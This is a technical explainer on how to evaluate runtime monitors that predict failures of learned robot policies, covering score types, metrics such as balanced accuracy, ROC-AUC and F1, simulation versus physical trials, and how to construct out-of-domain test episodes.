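# Evaluating robot runtime monitors on physical robots

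## What a robot runtime monitor does and how it is scored

A robot runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside a learned robot controller and raises an alarm when the robot appears to be failing at its task, or about to fail. The robot can then stop, back up or ask a person for help. Learned controllers need monitoring because they fail in ways their designers cannot list beforehand. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) names object shape and position, lighting and the phrasing of an instruction among the changes that can disrupt them. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, sorts safeguards into those that act on the plan before the robot moves, those that act on the controller's proposed actions, and those that act during execution, which include runtime monitors.

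### One task, step by step

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) ran thirteen tasks on a Franka arm, a common research robot. In one task, the instruction was "pick up the lid and place it on the pot", and each attempt had a limit of 400 timesteps. The learned controller is called the policy. In *SAFE*, the policy was a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is built on a pretrained vision-language model. A VLA takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. One attempt from start to finish is a rollout, and each rollout is labelled a success or a failure at the end.

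At each planning step, the policy receives the current images, the instruction and the state of the arm, and outputs an action chunk, which is a plan for the next several timesteps. The arm executes the first part of the plan, and then the policy plans again from new images.

The monitor sits in the same loop and reads the camera images, the policy's internal features, the proposed actions, or a mixture of these. It computes a score, a single number that should be higher when failure is more likely, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the gripper closes on the lid's knob at step 150, the lid slips out, and the empty gripper carries on towards the pot. A useful monitor's score climbs soon after step 150 and crosses the threshold well before step 400. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the score and the threshold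 as separate stages, so an engineer can swap one and keep the other. The threshold may stay constant or vary over the rollout. Developers usually set it from calibration rollouts, often with conformal prediction, which bounds the rate of false alarms under certain assumptions.

The monitor flags a rollout if the score rises above the threshold even once. If the robot places the lid perfectly but the score spikes above the threshold at one of the 400 steps, the rollout counts as a false alarm. With a constant threshold, the verdict therefore depends only on the rollout's highest score.

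### Where the score comes from

One family of monitors measures how far the current situation is from the training data. The policy turns each observation into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises it, and the monitor compares this vector with those from the training data. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ), where f is the current feature vector, μ is the average over the training data and Σ is its covariance. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features varied little. This kind of score requires access to the training data but no failed rollouts.

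A second family of monitors checks for inconsistency between successive action plans. The policy replans before its previous plan has run out, so consecutive plans overlap. In the chair-pushing experiment in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the policy planned 16 actions and the robot executed 4, so the old and new plans overlapped for 12 timesteps. If successive plans disagree badly and keep disagreeing, the robot is probably failing. Single plans can differ by chance because the policy samples them at random, so the paper's method, STAC, draws a batch of plans at each step (256 in that experiment) and measures the statistical distance between successive batches. This is slow, so Xu and colleagues left STAC out of their hardware tests. Seligmann and colleagues compare just one plan with the next and smooth the result over time. *ActProbe*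 (2026) combines a similar consistency error with the size of the planned actions.

Other monitors are classifiers trained on past failures. Gu and colleagues feed the policy's internal features into a small neural network and train it on successful and failed rollouts from many tasks, each labeled only at the end. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains on camera images instead and adds a second network that predicts how the scene will look to the classifier after the proposed actions, so the score can rise before the arm moves. Someone has to collect the failures used to train these classifiers, and the next failure may not resemble any of them.

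The last family uses a vision-language model to judge progress. Agia, Sinha and colleagues gave the model a video of the rollout so far, a description of the task, the time limit and the time elapsed, and asked it to answer "ok" or "failure". They included the elapsed time because a slow robot halfway through a task looks much like a stuck one. They queried the model twice per rollout. Agia reports a mean response time of 14 seconds for GPT-4o, which is acceptable for detecting a stalled arm but too slow to stop one that is about to hit the table.

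Monitors often combine these families and raise an alarm whenever any one component crosses its threshold. Because this rule can only add alarms, it catches at least as many failures as each component alone and raises at least as many false alarms.

### Forty invented rollouts

Suppose a laboratory runs the lid task 40 times and lets every rollout continue for the full 400 steps. The policy fails 16 times and succeeds 24 times. The monitor's threshold is 0.6. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the highest score in each rollout takes one of five values.

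| Highest score | Failed rollouts | Successful rollouts | First alarm in the failed rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 1 | step 160 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 | step 240 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | none |
| 0.3 | 1 | 6 | none |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8 | none |
| Total | 16 | 24 | |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of failed rollouts with an alarm, here 12 of 16, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of successful rollouts with an alarm, here 4 of 24, or 16.7%. The true-negative rate is one minus the false-positive rate, or 83.3%.

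Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, here 79.2%. A monitor that always alarms has a true-positive rate of 100% and a true-negative rate of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A monitor that never alarms also gets 50%, and a coin flip gets 50% in expectation, whatever the mix of failures and successes. Ordinary accuracy, the share of rollouts with the right verdict, has no such fixed baseline. It is 80% in the table, but a monitor that never alarmed would still get 60%. Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy under the heading "accuracy", which can mislead.

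Unlike these figures, ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold of 0.6. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one, with a tie counting as half. There are 16 × 24 = 384 such pairs. Each of the eight failures at 0.9 scores higher than 23 successes and ties with one, so it contributes 23.5 to the total, or 188 for all eight. The four failures at 0.7 contribute 21.5 each, the two at 0.5 contribute 17 each, and the last two contribute 11 and 4. The total is 323, and 323/384 is 84.1%. Chance is again 50%. A vision-language model that answers only "ok" or "failure" gives no graded score, so its ROC-AUC equals its balanced accuracy.

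ROC-AUC measures how well some threshold could separate successful rollouts from failed ones, but a high score doesn't show that an engineer will find that threshold in advance. Differences in rollout length can also inflate the score. LIBERO, a widely used simulation benchmark, ends a rollout when the task succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit, so Gu and colleagues point out that a monitor that only counted elapsed steps would appear perfect. On LIBERO, they therefore scored every rollout of a task at the length of the shortest one. On the real arm, they ran all rollouts of a task for the same number of steps, successful or not.

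Detection time is the point of the first alarm in a failed rollout, as a fraction of the maximum length. An alarm at step 160 counts as 0.4 and one at step 240 as 0.6. Gu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both count a missed failure as 1, so the average over the 16 failures is (8 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 1)/16 = 0.60. Without the four misses, the average is 0.47. This difference matters in published comparisons because Xu and colleagues average the alarm time from the start of the rollout and give no value when a monitor flags nothing, which implies that they leave misses out. Under that rule, a monitor that catches only the early, obvious failures gets a low average detection time.

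Detection time means little alone, even with misses counted. Seligmann and colleagues point out that a monitor which always alarms at the first step has no delay but is unusable. Liu and colleagues therefore give each detected failure a credit of one minus its detection time, average the credits over all failures, and average that result with the true-negative rate. For the table, this time-weighted accuracy is (0.40 + 0.833)/2, or 61.7%, while the monitor that alarms at once gets 50%. None of these measures shows whether the alarm came before or after the lid slipped, because that requires someone to mark the failure onset, the moment when the failure begins.

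### F1 and the failure rate

Many detection papers report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that were correct. The monitor in the table raised 16 alarms, 12 of them in failed rollouts, so its precision is 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here both are 75%, so F1 is 75% too. Whether that is good depends on what a worthless monitor would get, and for F1 the answer changes from one test set to the next. Let p be the failure rate, the share of rollouts that fail. A monitor that always alarms catches every failure, so its recall is 1. A share p of its alarms are correct, so its precision is p. Substituting gives

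F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

With 16 failures in 40, p is 0.4 and the worthless monitor scores 57%. In the next table, only the policy's failure rate changes, while the example monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same.

| Failure rate | F1 if the monitor always alarms | F1 of the example monitor | Balanced accuracy of the example monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 46% | 79% |
| 40% | 57% | 75% | 79% |
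| 50% | 67% | 78% | 79% |
| 80% | 89% | 84% | 79% |

The monitor is equally good in every row, but its F1 nearly doubles from the first row to the last, where it is still lower than the F1 of an alarm that always sounds. An F1 reported without the failure rate is therefore close to uninterpretable. Out-of-domain tests, which put the policy under conditions outside those of its training and validation, usually raise the failure rate, and F1 then rises with no improvement in the monitor. The experimenter can also fix the rate by design. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task on the real arm, which would put the always-alarm F1 at 67%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which Seligmann and colleagues report, also rises with the failure rate p, since a random score gets an area of roughly p.

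### Novelty is not failure

Monitors in the first family measure novelty and use it to predict failure, but novel inputs don't always cause failure, and inputs that cause failure don't always look novel. If every training lid was steel, a red lid may move the features a long way from the training average even though the arm places it perfectly well, which makes it a case of harmless novelty. A failure-causing shift, such as a lid with a knob too wide for the gripper, may look almost ordinary even though every grasp fails.

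Researchers disagree about whether out-of-domain conditions should count as failures. Xu and colleagues treat failure detection as out-of-domain detection, reasoning that their policies learn only from successful demonstrations, so a failure must lie outside the training data. Gu and colleagues object that a general-purpose policy will constantly meet unfamiliar tasks and complete some of them, so an unfamiliar task should not count as a failure. The objection seems right for any robot whose surroundings change. In Agia's simulated box-closing task, monitors that measured distance between image features had a perfect true-positive rate in out-of-domain rollouts, but they also raised an alarm in every such rollout that the policy completed, as a monitor that always alarms would.

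Robots can also fail in familiar conditions. Seligmann and colleagues note that a policy can produce contradictory plans when nothing in the scene looks unusual, and that their own monitor can miss a robot that stops confidently or ignores its instruction. So a test that only checks whether the alarm goes off in unusual scenes measures novelty detection. A test of failure prediction needs unusual scenes in which the robot succeeds and ordinary ones in which it fails.

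Such rollouts are easier to collect in simulation than on a physical robot. Each real rollout takes a person's time, so Xu and colleagues used 50 for their hardware tasks and 2,000 for their simulated tasks. Much of the evidence for any given monitor therefore comes from simulation, which can either understate or overstate how well the monitor works on a physical robot. Agia's vision-language monitor did better on a real chair than on simulated boxes, but Gu and colleagues found that the features separating success from failure in simulation were much harder to tell apart on the real arm. Kim and colleagues ask what each safety result supports and what it leaves unproved. For runtime monitors, this means asking what an engineer can infer about alarms on a physical robot from a detection figure obtained in simulation.

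## Choosing between simulation, recorded rollouts and live trials

An engineer can test a monitor in a simulator, on recorded rollouts from a physical robot (replay), or on the robot while it works (live trials). Simulation is inexpensive and lets the engineer see every outcome, but its images, contacts and timing are artificial. Replay uses real images and failures, but it leaves out the monitor's computation time and any effect its alarms would have had. Live trials include both, but if the robot stops at an alarm, the engineer cannot tell whether it would have failed.

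### What the common simulators leave out

Simulated tests of monitors often use LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus or SimplerEnv. LIBERO has suites of tasks that vary the spatial layout, the objects or the goal. It also has LIBERO-10, a suite of ten long tasks, which *SAFE* used because it is reputed to be the hardest. LIBERO-Plus perturbs the LIBERO tasks to test how well a policy generalises, and Seligmann and colleagues used it in their simulated tests. SimplerEnv recreates the scenes of existing real-robot datasets, so a policy trained on a physical robot can run in it.

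Whether a policy was trained on simulated or real images matters for monitors that measure novelty. On LIBERO, researchers usually run policies fine-tuned on simulated demonstrations, so ordinary rendered images are familiar to the policy. In SimplerEnv, the policy was trained on real camera images, so every rendered image is at least slightly out of domain.

All three simplify the physical world. Contact is especially hard to reproduce. Whether a lid slips out of the gripper, for example, depends on friction and tiny position errors, which a simulator reduces to a few parameters. Cloth, cables and bags are even harder because they change shape at every touch. A simulator can vary the lighting and add noise to its images, but someone has to guess how much the real camera's images will vary. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with simulated and physical tasks, adds calibration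 errors in the cameras and the robot, delays between a command and the motion, and small errors that build up over a rollout.

Simulators also tend to hide the delay a monitor would cause on a real robot. Simulated time usually pauses while the policy and the monitor compute, so a monitor that needs two seconds per step doesn't delay the simulated arm. *SAFE* could therefore include STAC, which samples many plans at each step, in its simulated tests, although the researchers judged it too slow for their real arm.

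### A good success rate does not validate a monitor's score

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced SimplerEnv, found a strong correlation between policies' success rates in simulation and on real robots. On scenes from BridgeData V2, a real-robot dataset, the simulator ranked the policies correctly on every task but one. The paper recommends making the simulated images match the real ones as closely as possible, because some policies were much more sensitive than others to the remaining visual differences.

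That is good evidence about success rates, but a success rate records only whether each rollout succeeded. The arm can place the lid correctly both in simulation and on the real robot while the policy's internal features differ a great deal. Suppose a monitor measures distance from real training images. On the real robot, its score peaks at about 20 in successful rollouts and 35 in failed ones, so a threshold of 28 separates them. Now suppose the rendered images add 15 to every score and change nothing else. The simulated success rate still matches the real one, and so does the ROC-AUC, since the scores keep the same order. But the simulated peaks are 35 and 50, so an engineer who sets the threshold between them, at 43, will miss every failure on the real robot. If the rendering error varied from one scene to the next, the ROC-AUC would be wrong too.

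Action noise causes similar trouble for monitors that compare successive plans. A real arm rarely ends up exactly where the policy sent it, so the next plan starts from a slightly different position, and the two plans disagree a little even when nothing is wrong. Seligmann and colleagues divide the disagreement by the robot's speed, with a minimum speed to avoid dividing by a number near zero. On one of their physical tasks, detection improved as they lowered this minimum but got sharply worse below 0.01, where the division began to amplify the noise of a nearly stationary arm. An engineer tuning the minimum in a simulator without that noise might not see this drop in detection.

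A monitor's results in simulation can differ greatly from its results on physical robots. With X-VLA, a relatively small VLA, STAC's area under the precision-recall curve averaged 1.00 on LIBERO-Plus but ranged from 0.18 to 0.98 over six physical tasks. With the larger π0.5, it averaged 0.45 in simulation and was at least 0.61 on every physical task. The tasks and failure rates also differed between the settings, so the simulator does not account for the whole gap. Still, anyone relying on the simulated figures would have chosen STAC for X-VLA rather than π0.5, which was the wrong choice for the physical tasks. *SAFE* leaves open whether a detector trained in simulation would work on a real robot at all.

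### RoboDojo: the same policies in both settings

Chen and colleagues ran 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks and ten of those policies on 18 physical tasks. They say they did not build matching simulated and physical versions of the tasks. The simulated tasks use one two-armed robot and the physical tasks use three. For most policies, they trained three copies for the simulated tests and ran each copy 50 times per task. The physical tests used one trained copy per robot and ten trials per task, or 180 trials per policy.

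| Policy | Simulated success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| X-VLA | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| StarVLA-α | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| GalaxeaVLA | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| π0 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 1.1% | 7.2% |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.14% | 0.6% |
| DM0 | 0.05% | 0.0% |

Chen and colleagues call the two settings "only partially aligned". The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Much of that correlation comes from the last two policies, which rarely succeed in either setting. Among the other eight, it is only about 0.27. InternVLA-A1, for example, ranks eighth of the ten in simulation but second on the physical robots.

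Some of the disagreement is noise. When Chen and colleagues repeated the whole physical test three times for three of the policies, the overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. That is enough to reorder the policies around 4%, but too little to explain the disagreement over InternVLA-A1. On single tasks, the standard deviation reached 23.1 points, so judging a monitor from ten rollouts of one task is risky.

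The rest could come from the simulator, the change of tasks or the change of robots, and the design cannot separate these. Expert human operators completed 76% of the simulated episodes and all of the physical ones, so the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty. RoboDojo is therefore compatible with the strong correlation in SimplerEnv, where the simulated scenes copy the real ones. It shows that a simulated ranking, even one based on success rates, may not carry over to different physical tasks. It does not test monitor scores.

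RoboDojo also shows how easily a simulated out-of-domain test can become too severe. In 12 of the simulated tasks, half of the episodes use randomised backgrounds, clutter, objects and lighting. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, the best policy overall in simulation, averaged 22.0 points out of 100 for task progress in the standard scenes and 1.6 in the randomised ones. With so few successes in unusual scenes, such a test can't show whether a monitor is predicting failure or only detecting novelty. A milder perturbation, under which the policy still succeeds fairly often, is much better.

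Physical trials need not be very slow, although slowness is the usual reason for preferring simulation. Chen and colleagues used standard rigs and a fixed reset procedure to complete 180 physical trials of π0.5 in 202 minutes, including resets, or a little over a minute per trial. Building such a rig takes far longer, but once it exists, a laboratory can run a hundred rollouts of a short task in an afternoon.

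### What replay hides

Replay is the fairest way to compare monitors, because each one runs on the same rollouts, whose outcomes are already known. Testing new ideas this way also takes little effort. Seligmann and colleagues scored each of their physical rollouts with three random seeds to see how much the scores varied by chance. On a live robot, they would have had to repeat every rollout. *SAFE* also reports replay results for the physical arm, averaged over five random divisions of the tasks into training and test sets.

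Replay only works if the recordings contain everything the monitor reads. For most monitors, this means the camera images as the policy received them, the robot's state, the instruction and every action plan, all with timestamps. If the monitor uses the policy's internal features, the engineer must save those too or recompute them from the images. Recomputed features can differ from the originals because many policies start each plan from random noise. Seligmann and colleagues avoid this by using the same noise sample every time they extract features.

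Even a perfect recording doesn't account for the time a monitor takes to compute. Seligmann and colleagues compared their monitor with three others, for which they drew 32 samples at each step. The three others were too slow to run in real time, so the team scored them on recordings. In *SAFE*, generating ten plans instead of one made the policy π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST 2.21 times slower on an RTX 3090 graphics card, even with optimised code.

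At those ratios, a policy that normally needs 100 milliseconds to plan would need 152 or 221 milliseconds. If the arm keeps following its old plan at 20 centimetres per second, it travels an extra 1 or 2.4 centimetres before the new plan arrives, and the new plan is based on an older image. If the arm waits instead, it stops and starts, unlike anything in its demonstrations. Either way, the robot ends up in different positions and the cameras record different images. Seligmann and colleagues warn that the extra delay can push the robot out-of-domain. A slow monitor could therefore cause some of the failures it is meant to detect, and a recording made without the monitor would not include those failures.

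A replay score for a slow monitor describes how it would perform if computation took no time. If a monitor does badly on recordings even without that delay, there is little reason to make it faster. But a good replay score may not hold on the robot, and a replay comparison between a slow monitor and a fast one is biased toward the slow one.

Monitors that add little computation time raise much less concern. The monitor from Seligmann and colleagues increased the time per step from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 for π0.5, on an RTX 5090. The one in *SAFE* took less than a millisecond. Preparation has no effect on the rollouts because it happens before the robot moves. Seligmann and colleagues took about 70 minutes to compute statistics over the training data for one task, while two alternatives that require training a network took 153 and 183 minutes.

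A slow monitor can also run on a separate computer, which leaves the policy's speed unchanged but delays the alarm. If the monitor is a vision-language model that takes 14 seconds to reply, a replay that ignores this delay will record the alarm at the time of the last image in the video, but on a real robot the alarm would arrive 14 seconds later. The engineer should add the measured computing time to every detection time and discard any alarm that would arrive after the rollout ended.

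### When the alarm hides the outcome

In a live trial, the monitor runs at its real speed, and its alarms can stop the robot. If an alarm stops the arm as the gripper closes on a lid, evaluators cannot know whether the lid would have slipped or the arm would have placed it correctly. That rollout therefore cannot count towards either the true-positive rate or the false-positive rate.

The simplest remedy is silent running, in which the monitor runs on the robot in real time and logs its alarms without stopping the robot. Alarms therefore don't cut any rollout short before it succeeds or fails, and any delay in the monitor affects the results as it would in normal use. A person still stands by with an emergency stop, but they shouldn't see the alarms, because seeing one would make them quicker to stop the rollout. Silent running is the best way to measure detection on a physical robot, but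 it can't show whether stopping, backing up or calling for help would have saved the task.

To test the response to alarms as well, the laboratory can let alarms stop the robot in most rollouts but allow a random share to continue. Software should choose which rollouts continue, at the first alarm in each. If the operator chooses, they will probably let the harmless-looking rollouts continue, and the alarms will look less justified than they were.

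Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 40 rollouts, the software lets 20 of them continue, and 14 of those fail. The estimated share of justified alarms is 14/20, or 70%. The 95% Wilson interval for this proportion runs from 48% to 85%, so the data are compatible with a monitor whose alarms are wrong half the time. With silent running, all 40 rollouts would have continued, and if 28 had failed, the estimate would still be 70% but the interval would narrow to 55% to 82%. Stopping rollouts therefore makes the estimate less precise.

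The same numbers give the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose another 60 rollouts had no alarm, and 6 of them failed. Half of the alarmed rollouts continued, so each one that continued counts twice. That gives an estimated 28 failures and 12 successes among the alarmed rollouts, and 34 failures and 66 successes overall. The estimated true-positive rate is therefore 28/34, or about 82%, and the estimated false-positive rate is 12/66, or about 18%.

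| Treatment of the 20 stopped rollouts | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count each continued rollout twice | 28/34 = 82% | 12/66 = 18% |
| Leave out the stopped rollouts | 14/20 = 70% | 6/60 = 10% |
| Assume every alarm was right | 40/46 = 87% | 0/54 = 0% |

Leaving out the rollouts that the monitor stopped discards alarms but keeps every silent rollout, so the measured detection and false-alarm rates are both too low. Assuming that every alarm was correct rules out false alarms by definition. If an evaluation reports no false alarms from trials in which every alarm stopped the robot, it may have made this assumption.

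Operator interventions can also hide a rollout's outcome. Chen and colleagues report that the policy DM0 often moved so erratically on the physical robots that it needed close watching or a safety intervention. If an operator has to halt some of the continued rollouts, the evaluator can give the share of justified alarms as a range. For example, if the operator halts 3 of the 20 rollouts and 12 of the other 17 fail, the share lies between 12/20 and 15/20, or 60% and 75%, before allowing for sampling error.

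If a failure could injure someone, damage the robot or break something expensive, the robot must stop at every alarm, which rules out both silent running and random continuation. This applies to tasks involving knives, hot liquids, heavy loads or a fast arm within reach of a person. The laboratory can sometimes make the failure harmless, for example by replacing a glass with a plastic cup, although the new object may change the monitor's scores. It can also exclude dangerous tasks from the random draw beforehand, but then the estimate covers only the remaining tasks. A simulator removes the danger, because the engineer can save the state at the alarm and continue from there, but the result is then subject to all the doubts about simulated scores.

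### An order of work

The cheaper settings should come first, because they can eliminate bad monitors before anyone spends time at the robot.

1. Test many monitors in simulation, with perturbations mild enough that the policy still succeeds fairly often. This can find bugs, expose types of failure that a monitor misses, and support a claim about detection in that simulator. It can't supply the threshold for the real robot. Simulated and physical trials can contribute to a single estimate, but only with enough physical trials to correct the simulator's errors.
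2. Measure the time per step on the robot's own computer, with the policy and monitor running together. This supports a claim about speed and shows which monitors could run live at all.
3. Record physical rollouts to the end without a monitor, and replay the surviving monitors on them. This supports a claim about how well each score separates real successes from real failures when the monitor doesn't affect the robot. For a monitor that slows the policy, the claim holds only if computation is free.
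4. Fix the threshold, then run the chosen monitor silently in new physical rollouts. These support a claim about true-positive rate, false-positive rate and detection time on that robot, for those tasks and conditions. The laboratory should also compare the policy's success rate with and without the monitor running, since a drop would suggest that the delay is doing harm.
5. Turn on the response to alarms and let a random share of the alarmed rollouts continue where that is safe. Only this step supports a claim that the whole system, including the stop and whatever follows it, prevents failures. If every alarm has to stop the robot, the laboratory can report how often the alarms occurred and how many failures they missed, but it can't report how many of the alarms were justified.

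## Constructing out-of-domain episodes on a physical robot

An engineer builds an out-of-domain episode by changing one thing in the scene, the instruction or the hardware and then running the policy as usual. The hard part is keeping everything else in the trial the same and making the change small enough that the policy still has some chance of success.

### Record the normal conditions

An engineer can tell whether a scene is out-of-domain only by comparing it with a record of the conditions under which the policy was trained and validated. In a drawer task from Seligmann and colleagues, the training demonstrations contained one to three cubes, so a scene with four cubes is out-of-domain and a scene with two is not. For the lid task, the record would include the area of the table where the lid started, the lids and pots used, the lamp setting, the camera position, the exact instruction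 and the wear on the gripper pads.

A laboratory that downloads a finished policy often can't reconstruct this record. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) ran two VLAs on a Franka arm. It fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations because the released version never succeeded in preliminary trials, but used π0-FAST as released. For a policy like π0-FAST, the practical choice is to define normal as the conditions in which the laboratory itself has measured a good success rate.

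If a policy's success rate in familiar scenes is already low, a change to the scene can't lower it much. In the normal rollouts that Rajaprakash and colleagues used to train and calibrate their monitors, π0 succeeded 31 times out of 86 and π0-FAST 44 times out of 85. In the altered rollouts, π0 succeeded 15 times out of 62 and π0-FAST 25 times out of 63, about 12 percentage points lower for each. The researchers balanced some of these sets by outcome, so the shares are not exact success rates. Still, both policies clearly failed often in familiar scenes, which gives a monitor many ordinary failures to detect.

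### Decide what to change

The engineer should list possible changes to each of the following: objects, layout, lighting, clutter, camera, instruction and physical properties such as weight or stiffness. Otherwise the test tends to include only the easiest changes. A published taxonomy, such as *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), can serve as a longer checklist. Rajaprakash and colleagues cite it among studies showing that VLAs do worse under clutter, new lighting or reworded instructions.

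Seligmann and colleagues altered six physical tasks and ran two policies on each. The last two columns give the number of normal rollouts and the number of altered rollouts.

| Task | What the robot does | What changed | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Stacks one small block on another | Block positions and colours; three blocks instead of two | 40, 35 | 50, 34 |
| Drawer | Puts all red cubes in a drawer and closes it | More cubes, and cubes of other colours | 80, 41 | 49, 38 |
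| Cups | Puts one cup inside another | Cups outside the usual area, fewer than five cups, cups of other sizes | 181, 54 | 65, 40 |
| Kitchen | Moves a carrot from a pan to a pot, replaces the lid and puts the pan in the sink | Distractor objects, a shifted toy kitchen, other objects instead of the carrot | 41, 31 | 41, 21 |
| Stack T | Stands a T-shaped object upright and stacks another on top | Larger shifts in starting position than in training | 50, 51 | 53, 51 |
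| Mixer | Puts the cup named in the instruction into a toy mixer | Larger shifts of the mixer and cups than in training | 50, 30 | 51, 30 |

All of these changes are to objects, clutter or layout, and they are visible to the cameras before the arm moves. Good performance on these tasks therefore doesn't show that a monitor would detect a lid that looks normal but weighs twice as much.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, included a change that isn't visible to the cameras at first. Their Franka arm folds a rope into a pretzel shape. In some trials they moved the rope's starting position, and in others they rotated the rope about its own axis. The rope bends more easily in some directions than in others, so a rotated rope looks the same on the table but springs back towards its earlier shape when the robot lays one end down.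 A monitor can detect the rotation only from what happens during the rollout. Vertical shifts led to six failures, horizontal shifts to two and rotations to two. Without the number of trials for each change, these counts don't show which change was the most harmful.

Rajaprakash and colleagues tested more types of change, but simpler ones. For the instruction "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl", they added a soft toy, a marker or both, or replaced the background with a black or white one. They also reworded the instruction, for example as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". Other trials used new objects, or combined visual and verbal changes. Combined changes may be closer to what a robot meets in use, but when such a rollout fails, nobody can tell which change was responsible, so single changes should be tested first.

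The task must stay possible whatever the engineer changes. Seligmann and colleagues made sure of this in every altered setup, so standing still was never the right response. If a lid is too wide for any gripper, the rollout fails whatever the policy does, and a monitor could detect the failure from the lid alone. A person can check that the task is still possible by completing it in each altered setup with the arm under remote control.

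The goal should stay the same too. For their simulated tests, Rajaprakash and colleagues chose distractors that the instruction did not mention and that did not block the arm's usual path. They had a language model reword the instructions without changing the object, the action or the destination. They also told the robot not to do the task, which reversed the definition of success. π0's success rate fell from above 90% to the 50% range, which suggests it often carried on with the original task. A labelling script that still used the old goal would have counted those rollouts as successes.

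Finally, the policy has to run again under the new condition. If a soft toy is only pasted into recorded images, the robot's actions and the outcome still come from the old rollout. Rajaprakash and colleagues re-ran the policy every time and did not assume that the new rollout would match the original.

### Decide how large each change should be

The engineer should state each change in physical units where possible, such as centimetres, degrees, grams or a percentage of normal light. Another laboratory cannot repeat a condition described only as "lid placed further away".

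The size of the change also determines what the test can show. Seligmann and colleagues attribute their low overall success rates, which go down to 21% for X-VLA on Stack T, largely to altered setups in which most policies failed. As with RoboDojo's randomised scenes, this makes it hard to tell failure prediction from novelty detection. The rope changes were better because the policy still succeeded in half of the 20 altered trials. But the test included no normal trials, so it could not compare normal failures with altered successes. Römer and colleagues made that comparison only in simulation, where they had both kinds of rollout. In their simulated block-sorting task, the success rate was 89% in normal rollouts and 57% in altered ones, so the altered rollouts included many successes as well as failures.

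To find a suitable size, the engineer can start at the edge of the recorded range and move outwards. For the lid, the engineer might run five pilot trials at each of 2, 4 and 8 centimetres outside the demonstrated area. The test then uses a distance at which the policy succeeds in some trials and fails in others. It should also include a distance at which the policy nearly always succeeds, to test for false alarms. The pilot trials do not count towards the test, because the engineer used their outcomes to choose the distances.

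Pilot trials take robot time, so it helps to narrow the list of candidate setups first. Red teaming means searching for conditions that break a system, and predictive red teaming tries to identify them before the full trials. In their review of out-of-distribution monitoring, Rajaprakash and colleagues cite *Predictive Red Teaming: Breaking Policies Without Breaking Robots* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). A laboratory could try a simple version by photographing each setup, giving the policy the image without moving the arm, and ranking the setups by how far the planned actions or internal features differ from normal.

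This shortcut misses hidden changes such as extra weight. Also, if the ranking uses the same kind of score as the monitor under test, it will select conditions the monitor already reacts to. The engineer should therefore rank with a different score and add some conditions ranked as safe.

### Let the policy fail on its own

An engineer who needs failures could also stage them, for example by steering the arm to make it drop the lid. For *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) gathered 2,197 robot attempts from fourteen public sources to test how well vision-language models judge finished recordings, and sorted the sources by how the failures came about.

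| Origin of failures | Sources | How they arose |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 8 | In six sources, a policy failed on its own, on physical robots in four and in simulation in two. In the other two, human operators made real mistakes. |
| Planned | 3 | In two sources, a person made the arm fail on purpose. In the other, the arm followed a script that fixed the outcome. |
| Synthetic | 2 | One source edits successful trajectories so that the arm acts on the wrong object or leaves it in the wrong place. The other derives failures from quality scores on real clips. |
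| Undocumented | 1 | The source does not document how anyone verified the labels. |

Natural failures are often hard to see, such as when a peg stops just short of its hole or a gripper looks closed but isn't touching the object. Staged failures can be more obvious, and the staging may leave a trace. If an operator always drops the object from the same height, or a script always pauses before the error, a detector can learn to recognise the drop or the pause. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that a detector can score well by recognising such traces.

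Their own scores only modestly support this warning. Averaged over thirteen detectors, balanced accuracy ranged from 52% to 66% on the natural sources, compared with 61% and 72% on the two planned sources that contain both outcomes, and 61% and 66% on the synthetic ones. Staged failures were slightly easier to detect on average, but the ranges overlap, and the robots and tasks also differ. Guardian, a model built to detect robot failures, is the most suggestive case. It averaged 63% overall but 85% on the edited trajectories, which come from a benchmark released with Guardian. It may have learned the editing procedure, or it may just have been better suited to that dataset's robot and scenes.

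A stronger objection to staging, for most runtime monitors, is that the policy does not choose the actions when a person steers the arm. A monitor that compares successive action plans has no real plans to compare, and one that reads internal features would measure the policy's response to someone else's driving. Only a monitor that uses camera images alone could use such recordings, and even then the traces remain a concern. The two natural sources with human operators have the same limitation. To test a runtime monitor, the engineer should change the conditions and let the policy produce its own failures.

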